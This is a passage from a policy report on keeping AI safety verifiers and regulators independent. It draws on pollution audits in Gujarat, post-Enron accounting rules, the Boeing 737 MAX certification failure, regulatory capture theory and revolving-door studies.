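The figures are invented, and many auditors would be honest even if it lost them business. But the incentive works even if nobody is corrupt, because firms that give clients the benefit of the doubt keep more clients and over time come to dominate the market. The ban on fees that depend on results doesn't change the incentive, because Alder can pay the same fee for any report and then decline to renew the contract. The pressure would be strong in AI, where a verifier might have only one or two clients large enough to need verification.

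Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their packaged loans and could switch to a competitor if they disliked a rating. He expects IVOs to compete on speed and leniency in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because a bank could drop an unfavourable rating before investors saw it, whereas the government would already have an IVO's report when the developer changed verifiers. Officials could at least ask why a company had switched after a bad report.

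Scholl was answering Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. Freedman argues that private verifiers working to government standards would keep technical facts separate from politics. Scholl doubts this and cites vaccines, whose safety is well established but still politically disputed. His objection seems stronger against the FRONTIER Act than against a narrower scheme, because the Act would have IVOs weigh benefits against catastrophic risks, which goes beyond measurement.

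Current voluntary arrangements also let the company decide what an inspector can see. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's four embedded assessors have narrow assignments and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

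CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed their account and said they had broken rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues may now be more cautious with evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them what isn't in the documents.

Even if the companies being audited didn't pay the evaluators, people could still dispute their independence. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI catastrophe. A government that assigned the evaluators would have to decide whether such ties disqualify them.

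### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Plants used to choose and pay the firm themselves, and competition pushed fees so low that many fees would not have covered the cost of proper measurements.

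Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for the new rules. The other half carried on as before. For the chosen plants, the researchers made these changes:

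- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers went back to a random fifth of the auditors' readings and measured the same chimneys again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings proved more accurate earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to compare the auditors' readings with their own. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit, a pattern that honest error would not produce.

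Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual spread among plants. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Accurate reports might therefore have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them.

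In the earlier formula, random assignment and central payment reduce *d* to almost nothing, because a plant can't drop an auditor it didn't choose. Re-checks raise *c*. If officials re-checked a fifth of an IVO's work and always recognised leniency, the expected cost of a lenient report on Alder would rise from $0.6 million to $6 million. But Duflo and colleagues introduced assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. A law that copied only one might have a much smaller effect.

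### Proposals for evaluators that the company does not choose

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the Gujarat design in one respect, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These re-checks would be discretionary, though, and an IVO might reasonably guess that a busy office would seldom order them.

| Arrangement | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Re-checks |
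|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed fee | A random fifth of readings |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | None required |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed bodies | Not specified | At the Under Secretary's discretion |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | None announced |
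| American AI Security Act | The government does the review itself | The government | Not applicable |

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify who would choose and pay those reviewers. If the government assigned evaluators but companies negotiated the fees, a company could still reward a friendly evaluator. If the government also paid the evaluators but nobody re-checked their work, they would have little reason to flatter the company or to work hard.

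Other proposals address parts of how outside auditing would work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to companies choosing their own vendors and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. On 30 November, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), but such access doesn't determine who appoints them. Anthropic's own draft bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. To halt a model, the government would then have to ask a federal judge.

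The Gujarat design would need changes to work for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while there are roughly five frontier developers and a handful of qualified evaluators. Random assignment means little with only three candidates, especially if one has a conflict of interest. Evaluators also need months to learn a company's systems, so reassigning them every year would waste much of their time. The government could instead appoint an evaluator for a fixed term of, say, three years. The company could neither end nor renew the appointment, so it couldn't threaten the evaluator with losing the work. A levy on developers could pay for this, since the FRONTIER Act already charges them a fee to cover the cost of registration.

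Re-checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could take readings from the same chimney, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is dangerous. Officials could still rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, or check whether the same release records were really signed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with so few companies to inspect, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. On 10 November, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, review models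 before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company could release its model if the agency missed the deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

Under that rule, the quality of the review would depend on its staffing. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which has since been renamed, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues put a high-assurance audit at several million dollars a year. At $3 million each, audits of five developers would cost $15 million, 1.5 times the centre's annual budget. Private firms may therefore be unavoidable for now, which makes the rules on choosing and paying them more important.

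### Accounting after Enron

American accounting kept the system in which companies pay their own auditors, and tried to limit the conflicts of interest it creates. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Challenging Enron's books would have put both fees at risk. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2005.

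Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The company still pays its auditor, but independent board members now choose the firm, rather than the managers whose accounts are under review. Auditors may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems or sell it several other services, though they may still do tax work with the board's approval. The partner who leads an audit must rotate off after five years. If an auditor takes a top finance job at a client, the firm may not audit that client for a year. A company never has to change audit firms, and some have kept the same one for a century.

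The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits and check whether there is enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. They judged the evidence insufficient in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those rates are high for a profession with two decades of oversight, but they probably overstate the problem across the industry because inspectors deliberately pick risky audits. Insufficient evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong.

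Inspections seem to help. For years some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit local firms that audited companies listed in America. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who didn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the finding from Gujarat that auditors behaved better when someone might repeat their work.

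Re-checks lose much of their value if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be checked. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired a PCAOB inspector who brought a confidential list of planned inspections. Later leaks let partners clean up files before inspectors arrived, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

The FRONTIER Act applies none of the main Sarbanes-Oxley safeguards to IVOs. It does not require partner rotation, ban IVOs from consulting for the companies they inspect, or require independent directors to hire them. The Under Secretary could add some of these safeguards by regulation, and Congress could easily write the consulting ban into the bill. Leaving it out is an obvious gap, because a firm that finds flaws in a company's safety programme is well placed to sell the company the fixes.

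Accounting also shows how hard it is to punish an auditor that companies need. After Andersen failed, four large firms were left to audit most big companies, and governments have been reluctant to risk losing another. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000. If there were even fewer IVOs, officials would probably hesitate to revoke a licence.

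### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when the government hands over the work and loses track of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let private engineers certify aircraft parts on its behalf, because it could never employ enough specialists itself. Since 2009 Boeing has had its own certification unit, whose members work for Boeing but are supposed to represent the FAA. The unit and its support staff numbered about 1,500, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

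Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it switched on. The software relied on a single sensor. Key FAA engineers did not know about the expansion, and the agency had left much of the detailed safety review to Boeing. A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

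The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that some of Boeing's FAA representatives knew that a pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS, too long to save the aircraft, and that the FAA never heard about it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress had been pressing the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash.

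IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, who were paid by the company they were checking. But a failure like the one over MCAS could easily recur. AI developers change their models constantly, and the Commerce Department would learn about most changes through the IVO or the company. A small federal office that relied entirely on IVO reports could not tell when an early assessment no longer matched the model in use. The bill requires a new report when a finding becomes invalid, but this helps only if the IVO hears about the change.

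Congress responded by tightening delegation without ending it. A law of December 2020 gave the FAA power to approve the individual members of a company's certification unit, made it an offence for managers to interfere with them, and required the FAA to review the most critical new design features itself before delegating any work on them. An AI agency could divide the work in the same way, with private auditors checking records and routine updates and government engineers reviewing anything new and dangerous, such as a model's new ability to run AI research unsupervised.

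### How much power Congress can hand over

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. They may advise and assist, but a public official must make the final decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, including competitors who disagreed. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which private producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved or changed them.

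The Court applied that rule again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private nonprofit works out how much telephone companies must contribute to a fund for rural and low-income service, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the final rate. Challengers argued that the commission only rubber-stamped the figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by 6 votes to 3 because the commission kept the power to decide. Lower courts had also disagreed about a private authority that regulates horse racing and punishes violations, and a few days later the Court told them to reconsider several of those cases.

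The FRONTIER Act's IVO system looks fairly safe on this test. The Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods in advance and could order a fresh assessment, and only the government or a court could penalise a developer or halt a model. The risk would grow if Congress required developers to get an IVO's certificate before releasing a model, as some supporters of licensing might prefer. Alder could then lose months of sales because a private firm, perhaps one that also worked for its largest rival, refused to certify its model.

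A right of appeal to the Under Secretary would probably remove the constitutional objection if officials looked at the evidence themselves and could overrule the IVO. They would need engineers available at short notice to repeat the disputed tests, since a company waiting to sell a finished model loses money every day.

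## How does a regulator come to serve the industry it oversees?

Economists have argued since the 1970s that public regulators can end up serving the companies they oversee, even though government inspectors on fixed salaries, unlike private auditors, have no paying clients to please. Their theories help show when this is likely and which safeguards would make it harder at a new AI agency.

### Why an industry might want a regulator

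In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most economists in the 1960s had assumed that governments regulated industries to protect the public, and they treated harmful rules as mistakes.

Stigler started from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry could use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. He expected most industries to prefer keeping competitors out, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. Limits on imported oil, for example, cost American consumers $5 billion a year, though the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that the industry got limits instead because existing refiners would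 have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Spread over about 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to $25 each, which is hardly worth campaigning over, while a single refiner could have millions at stake. A politician who refuses favours to ten rich industries makes enemies of them all and wins few votes.

Stigler's examples were stronger than his statistics. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not approved a new major carrier since Congress created it in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even as the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler also tested whether states licensed occupations such as barbers and vets sooner where the trade was larger and more concentrated in cities, but more than half of his estimates were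 not statistically significant. A retrospective in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's faults. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", though later writers treat Stigler as its source.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, answered in 1976 that officials need support from more than one group. In his model, a regulator who raises an industry's price gains support from the companies and loses it among their customers. She stops raising the price when another dollar would lose her as much support as it gained. The price therefore ends up between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and the industry rarely gets everything it wants.

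Peltzman's version of Stigler's theory seems to fit AI better than the original. The companies that build frontier models are few and rich, as Stigler's theory requires, but they disagree with each other about regulation and face organised opponents such as publishers, unions and parents' groups. An AI agency would be most vulnerable to capture on technical questions that only developers follow closely, such as how to score a safety test.

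### What it takes to keep an inspector honest

Stigler and Peltzman wrote about politicians and whole industries, while Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, journal version 1991) looks at the official who holds the evidence. In their model, Congress regulates a company without knowing whether its costs are high or low, and relies on an agency that sometimes finds out. The agency can hide what it has learned but cannot forge evidence. A low-cost company earns extra profit as long as Congress stays ignorant, so it would be willing to share some of that profit with the agency in return for silence.

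Companies can reward regulators with cash bribes, but this is uncommon. Laffont and Tirole also list the hope of a later job, personal friendships, campaign money for politicians who have influence over the agency, and not criticising the agency in public. All of these are worth less to the regulator than what the company gives up, possibly much less. A bribe, for example, carries the risk of prison, and a job offer may never come.

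Let *D* be what hiding a finding is worth to the company, and *k* the share of each dollar spent on favours that the inspector actually enjoys. The most the company can usefully offer is worth *kD* to the inspector. Honesty is the better choice if its reward, or the expected penalty for dishonesty, is

*R* ≥ *kD*

Laffont and Tirole write the same condition in terms of 1 + λ, the cost of delivering a dollar of benefit, so *k* = 1/(1 + λ).

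Suppose the agency's inspector at Alder Labs, the fictional developer in earlier sections, finds that its model can help an amateur break into hospital networks. Reporting this would delay sales by two months and cost Alder $50 million a month, so *D* is $100 million. If only one cent of every dollar Alder spends on influence reaches the inspector, *k* is 1%, and the inspector needs a reward of at least $1 million for reporting to pay as well as staying silent.

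The penalty must be larger than that because the agency will not catch everyone. If it discovers one hidden finding in ten, the penalty has to be $10 million, far more than a civil servant could lose. If it discovers half of them, $2 million is enough, which is roughly what a well-paid official might earn over the rest of a career. Many inspectors would report the flaw without any financial incentive, but the calculation shows how strong a safeguard must be if the inspector cares only about money.

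An inspector who earns a bonus for finding problems might exaggerate them. Laffont and Tirole exclude this risk by assuming that nobody can forge evidence. AI test results leave more room for judgement, so the agency would have to limit bonuses to findings that a separate team had confirmed.

Reducing the temptation is cheaper. The table shows the Alder example with one factor changed at a time, using invented figures.

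| Safeguard | What changes | Reward needed | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *k* = 1%, *D* = $100 million | $1 million | |
| Bans on gifts, shares and quick moves to industry jobs | *k* falls to 0.5% | $500,000 | Fewer experts may want to work for the agency |
| Two inspectors each hold the evidence | Alder must win over both | $500,000 each | Higher staff costs |
| Protected whistleblowers, with a 60% chance that one reveals the flaw | *D* falls to $40 million | $400,000 | Leaks of trade secrets |
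| Limited sales while Alder fixes the flaw | *D* falls to $50 million | $500,000 | Less reason to fix flaws before applying |

Laffont and Tirole concluded that Congress should respond to the threat of capture mainly by reducing *D*. In their model, Congress does this by weakening the company's incentive to cut costs, which also shrinks the profit a low-cost company could hide. The public pays for this precaution even if nobody ever takes a bribe. The drawback in the last row of the table is similar. If a bad finding from a licensing agency had little consequence for the company, developers would have little reason to corrupt the inspectors, but also little reason to be careful.

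### Capture without bribery

The formula covers only favours that someone could in principle trace. But Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture need not involve corruption. They list gaps in expertise, the power to set the agenda and job moves among its usual channels. The next section examines job moves.

The gap in expertise matters because the agency can get information from the company for free. Suppose the agency can afford ten tests of Alder-4, and Alder hands over the results of 300. Even if all the results are accurate, the auditors will spend most of their time on the dangers that Alder thought of, using Alder's methods. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for a related problem, in which well-resourced companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone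 else involved in making a rule.

Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, another legal scholar, calls this cultural capture, and attributes it to officials identifying with people in the industry, respecting their status and having personal relationships with them. The agency's engineers would probably have studied with Alder's engineers and read the same papers. They might sincerely conclude that a risk is exaggerated, and then neither a bonus nor a penalty would change their minds. The agency could hire people from other backgrounds, such as hospital security or accident investigation, who would ask different questions.

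Companies can influence a regulator even more subtly by shaping its agenda. If developers persuade officials that "safety" means bioweapons and hacking, the agency may examine both thoroughly and never look at fraud or discrimination. Yew and Judge (2025) argue that technical claims about AI safety can also steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. A narrow agenda doesn't prove industry influence, though, because many people with no stake in the companies also think catastrophic risks should come first.

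### What would prove capture

People often call a regulator captured when they mean that it made a decision they dislike. Carpenter and Moss (2013), the editors of a book on preventing capture, set a stricter test. An accuser needs a testable account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved consistently or repeatedly away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss found that most accusers make no serious attempt to establish cause and effect.

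The public interest is the hardest part of regulatory capture to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, then asking whether special interests have bent policy away from those statutes. This works well for an agency with a precise mandate but would work badly for one whose law simply told it to license "sophisticated" models.

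Accusations of regulatory capture often fail because they don't show that industry influence caused the regulator's decision. State bank examiners, for example, seem to have been lenient partly because they were concerned for the local economy, and such leniency can be harmful without being capture. TIME magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat them as inherently high-risk. The outcome matches OpenAI's position, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, and the Parliament added some new requirements for the same models. To show that OpenAI caused the change, an investigator would need drafts, messages and testimony from the officials who made it.

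Capture is also a matter of degree. A weakly captured regulator does less good than it should, while a strongly captured one may leave the public worse off than having no regulator. Weak capture of an AI agency would therefore call for safeguards, and only strong capture would be a reason not to have the agency. Moss and Carpenter conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme accounts in which the largest companies inevitably buy their regulators.

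### Evidence from AI policy

AI companies try to influence policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted about 3,400 lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. But lobbying is legal, and officials need to hear from the companies, so the number is weak evidence of capture.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 the capture of academic research, and nine the companies' management of information. Seven named deference to the companies' status, and seven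 their influence over the media. These are informed opinions from a small, non-random sample. They suggest where to look for capture but cannot show how often any channel works.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested one of these channels directly. The team collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They removed mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664, and used a language model to extract every source cited. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should have contained the most of it.

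At equal length, comments from businesses had fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

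Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over the evidence. That seems right, but comments are the most visible way for companies to influence a regulator and perhaps the least important. A company can persuade officials with unpublished test results or in a private meeting, without citing anything. It can also leave the detailed argument to its trade association, and trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. The researchers could not tell what effect any citation had on a final rule.

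A company can openly shape the design of its regulator, as OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law shows. Under the proposal, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would work with developers to create its methods for measuring AI's ability to improve itself.

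Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology considers these testing methods the most lasting source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Congress could pass a neutral law and still end up with a regime shaped by industry if companies had written the tests. She accepts that most of the expertise is inside the companies, and proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text. She also warns that if Congress displaced state laws at once, while the federal tests took years to develop, companies would face neither for a time.

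By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is an attempt to influence policy but not yet capture, because no law has followed. Parts of the proposal also appear to go against OpenAI's interests, since it would make testing compulsory, which the White House has kept voluntary, and it rejects blanket protection from liability. Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework, which would let the government block or reverse releases that failed its tests. Two leading companies therefore disagree about the most important power a regulator could have. This fits Peltzman's picture of competing interests better than Stigler's picture of a single industry, though both companies would gain from a regulator that relied on their expertise.

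### Would a licence protect the leaders?

Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and a licence is the simplest way to do it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this to AI, arguing that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that laws written for a particular technology entrench the companies already in the lead. Dickinson would rely on general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, which courts can adapt as cases arise. That would leave no AI-specific rules for a licensing agency to distort, but it would mean waiting until harm occurs before acting.

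Cost is the simplest way a licence can favour large companies. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman makes this point about rules that may do good overall. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. A licence audit at the moderate level described earlier would cost at least $1 million, which is 0.1% of a $1 billion development budget but 10% of a $10 million one.

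A size threshold removes most of the regulatory burden on small developers. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would exempt a start-up with $10 million from its main duties. Mehta likewise ties duties to a developer's capability and reach, which would spare small and open-source projects. But Khan points out that a start-up still faces a barrier when it grows into the top tier, and that the effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. Having several tiers would make the increase in duties more gradual.

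The agency could also scale its fees to company size. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, but a company with fewer than 500 employees can usually have the fee waived for its first application. If an AI agency charged 0.1% of development spending, Alder would pay $1 million on a $1 billion budget, and a developer spending $10 million would pay $10,000. Each audit would cost the agency about the same, so large companies or taxpayers would have to cover the difference. A lower fee also wouldn't shorten the wait for a decision, which hurts a company with one product more than a company with eleven.

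A $1 million audit will not deter a frontier developer that can afford $1 billion for computing and staff. The greater risk is that existing companies will use the approval process to block newcomers. The old airline and trucking regulators made applicants show that the public needed another carrier, and they let existing carriers object. A statute could prevent this by requiring the AI agency to consider only safety and by barring competitors from objecting on any other ground.

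Politics can also favour small companies. Under the oil import scheme that Stigler criticised, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because numerous small firms have more votes than their market share suggests. AI start-ups, universities and open-source developers are numerous too. The leading AI companies were also not united in asking for strict licences in 2026. OpenAI's framework would let developers release models against the evaluator's advice, which a company that expected licensing to keep rivals out would be unlikely to propose. The argument that licensing protects incumbents is therefore a good reason to write thresholds and grounds for refusal into law, but a weak reason to have no licence at all.

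### Contact logs, a public advocate and open evidence

Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence of what the industry did, and a public log of its contacts with the regulator would supply some of it. The Federal Communications Commission requires most people who lobby its staff about a pending rule to file a summary of the conversation, usually within two business days. An AI agency could require the same for any meeting or message about a rule, licence or penalty, and record any documents the company handed over. If the agency raised a threshold so that Alder-4 fell below it, journalists could see whom officials had met beforehand.

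A log of conversations would be less effective with an inspector who works beside the company's engineers every day. Recording every conversation would make the important ones hard to find, so it would make sense to log only attempts to influence a decision. The log would also miss promises made over dinner, a shared outlook, and pressure that a company applied through the White House.

A public advocate would be an office with its own budget and lawyers that argues against the company's case. Most American states fund one to challenge electricity companies when they ask to raise their rates. In a companion paper subtitled *Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole explain that this can help because, although the regulator may side with the industry, a hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change the proposed decision. How well this works depends on how effective the watchdogs are.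 In the inspector example, an advocate with a 50% chance of exposing Alder's flaw would halve the value of hiding it, and therefore the reward the inspector needs.

The advocate would need to see the raw test results, be able to ask for more tests, and have secure funding. In 1978 Congress authorised an Office of Public Participation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power and gas, but the commission did not open it until 2021.

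Opposing pressures on a regulator don't necessarily cancel out. In Laffont and Tirole's model, environmentalists who want a factory to produce less can gain from keeping information from Congress, just as the company can. An advocate who wants AI development to stop might similarly prefer a reassuring test result to stay hidden. Advocates should therefore be able to add evidence to the record but not keep any out.

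Open comment would let people outside both the agency and the industry check the evidence. Federal agencies must already invite comments on most proposed rules. An AI agency could also publish the test methods and data behind a proposal, ask commenters to disclose who paid for the research they cite, and limit the length of submissions to avoid overwhelming officials. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that universities and civil society groups would supply much of the independent research.

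Officials might not use the public comments they receive. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time, apparently because it mainly wanted a record that would hold up in court. An agency could reduce this problem by asking for comments on a test method before settling on it, when changes are easier to make.

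Public comment would suit test methods better than individual licences. A 30-day comment period is a small delay for a method the agency will use for a year, but the same period for every model would hold up each release. Alder would also object that its test results reveal trade secrets. If the agency withheld them all, commenters could judge the test but not the results, and only the advocate could check the agency's reading of them.

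## Does the revolving door change what regulators do?

Job moves between regulators and industry affect how some officials behave, but the direction of the effect varies. American patent examiners and state insurance commissioners who later took industry jobs were more lenient before they left. Trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later moved to industry were, if anything, tougher. People have also moved in both directions between AI companies and government, but nobody has measured the effect.

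### What economists expected

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking theory. It doesn't require a secret bargain, because an official can avoid antagonizing the company without one.

The human capital theory predicts the opposite. If companies hire former officials mainly for their knowledge of the rules, an official gains by building that knowledge and demonstrating it through strict enforcement. Suppose an inspector at Alder Labs, the fictional developer, would like to join its safety team. She could overlook a weak test result, or she could impress Alder by finding a flaw that its own engineers had missed. Her best choice depends on whether Alder hires inspectors for their leniency or their expertise.

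Officials who expect companies to pay for their expertise may also regulate too much. If employers value people who understand complicated rules, officials benefit from keeping the rules complicated. Economists call this "regulatory schooling".

There is similar disagreement about regulators hired from industry. A former Alder engineer might take her old colleagues at their word, but she might also know which logs they never check.

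To find out whether the revolving door changes what regulators do, researchers need to compare regulators' decisions, not just count job moves. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) recounts a 2016 study by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, which found that 15 of the 55 medical reviewers (27%) who assessed cancer drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Bien and Prasad did not test whether those 15 had judged drugs differently from their colleagues.

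### Patent examiners and insurance commissioners

Examiners at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors usually apply through law firms, which also recruit former examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about one million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms where some of those examiners later worked.

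Some patent examiners approve more applications than others, and some law firms file better applications, so Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners. Suppose an examiner approves 70% of applications from the firm that later hires her and 60% from another firm, a gap of 10 points. If other examiners approve 66% and 65%, the first firm's applications are probably slightly better, which explains one point. The other nine points are specific to that examiner and that firm.

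Patent examiners approved 63% of applications overall. They granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Examiners could not have produced this difference by picking easy cases, because the patent office assigns applications within each technical group more or less at random.

An examiner might still have approved a firm's applications because she admired its work, and joined it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann made several further checks:

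- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer, by about 5 percentage points. These were firms where they might have hoped to work.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.
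- Patents that examiners granted to their later employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, a sign that the inventions were less important.

Together, these checks make a good case that job prospects caused the leniency, although the prospects were not randomly assigned. Admiration for one firm would not explain leniency toward neighbouring firms, or why the effect faded when hiring stopped. The overall damage was probably limited, because only 7% of applications went to examiners who later became patent practitioners.

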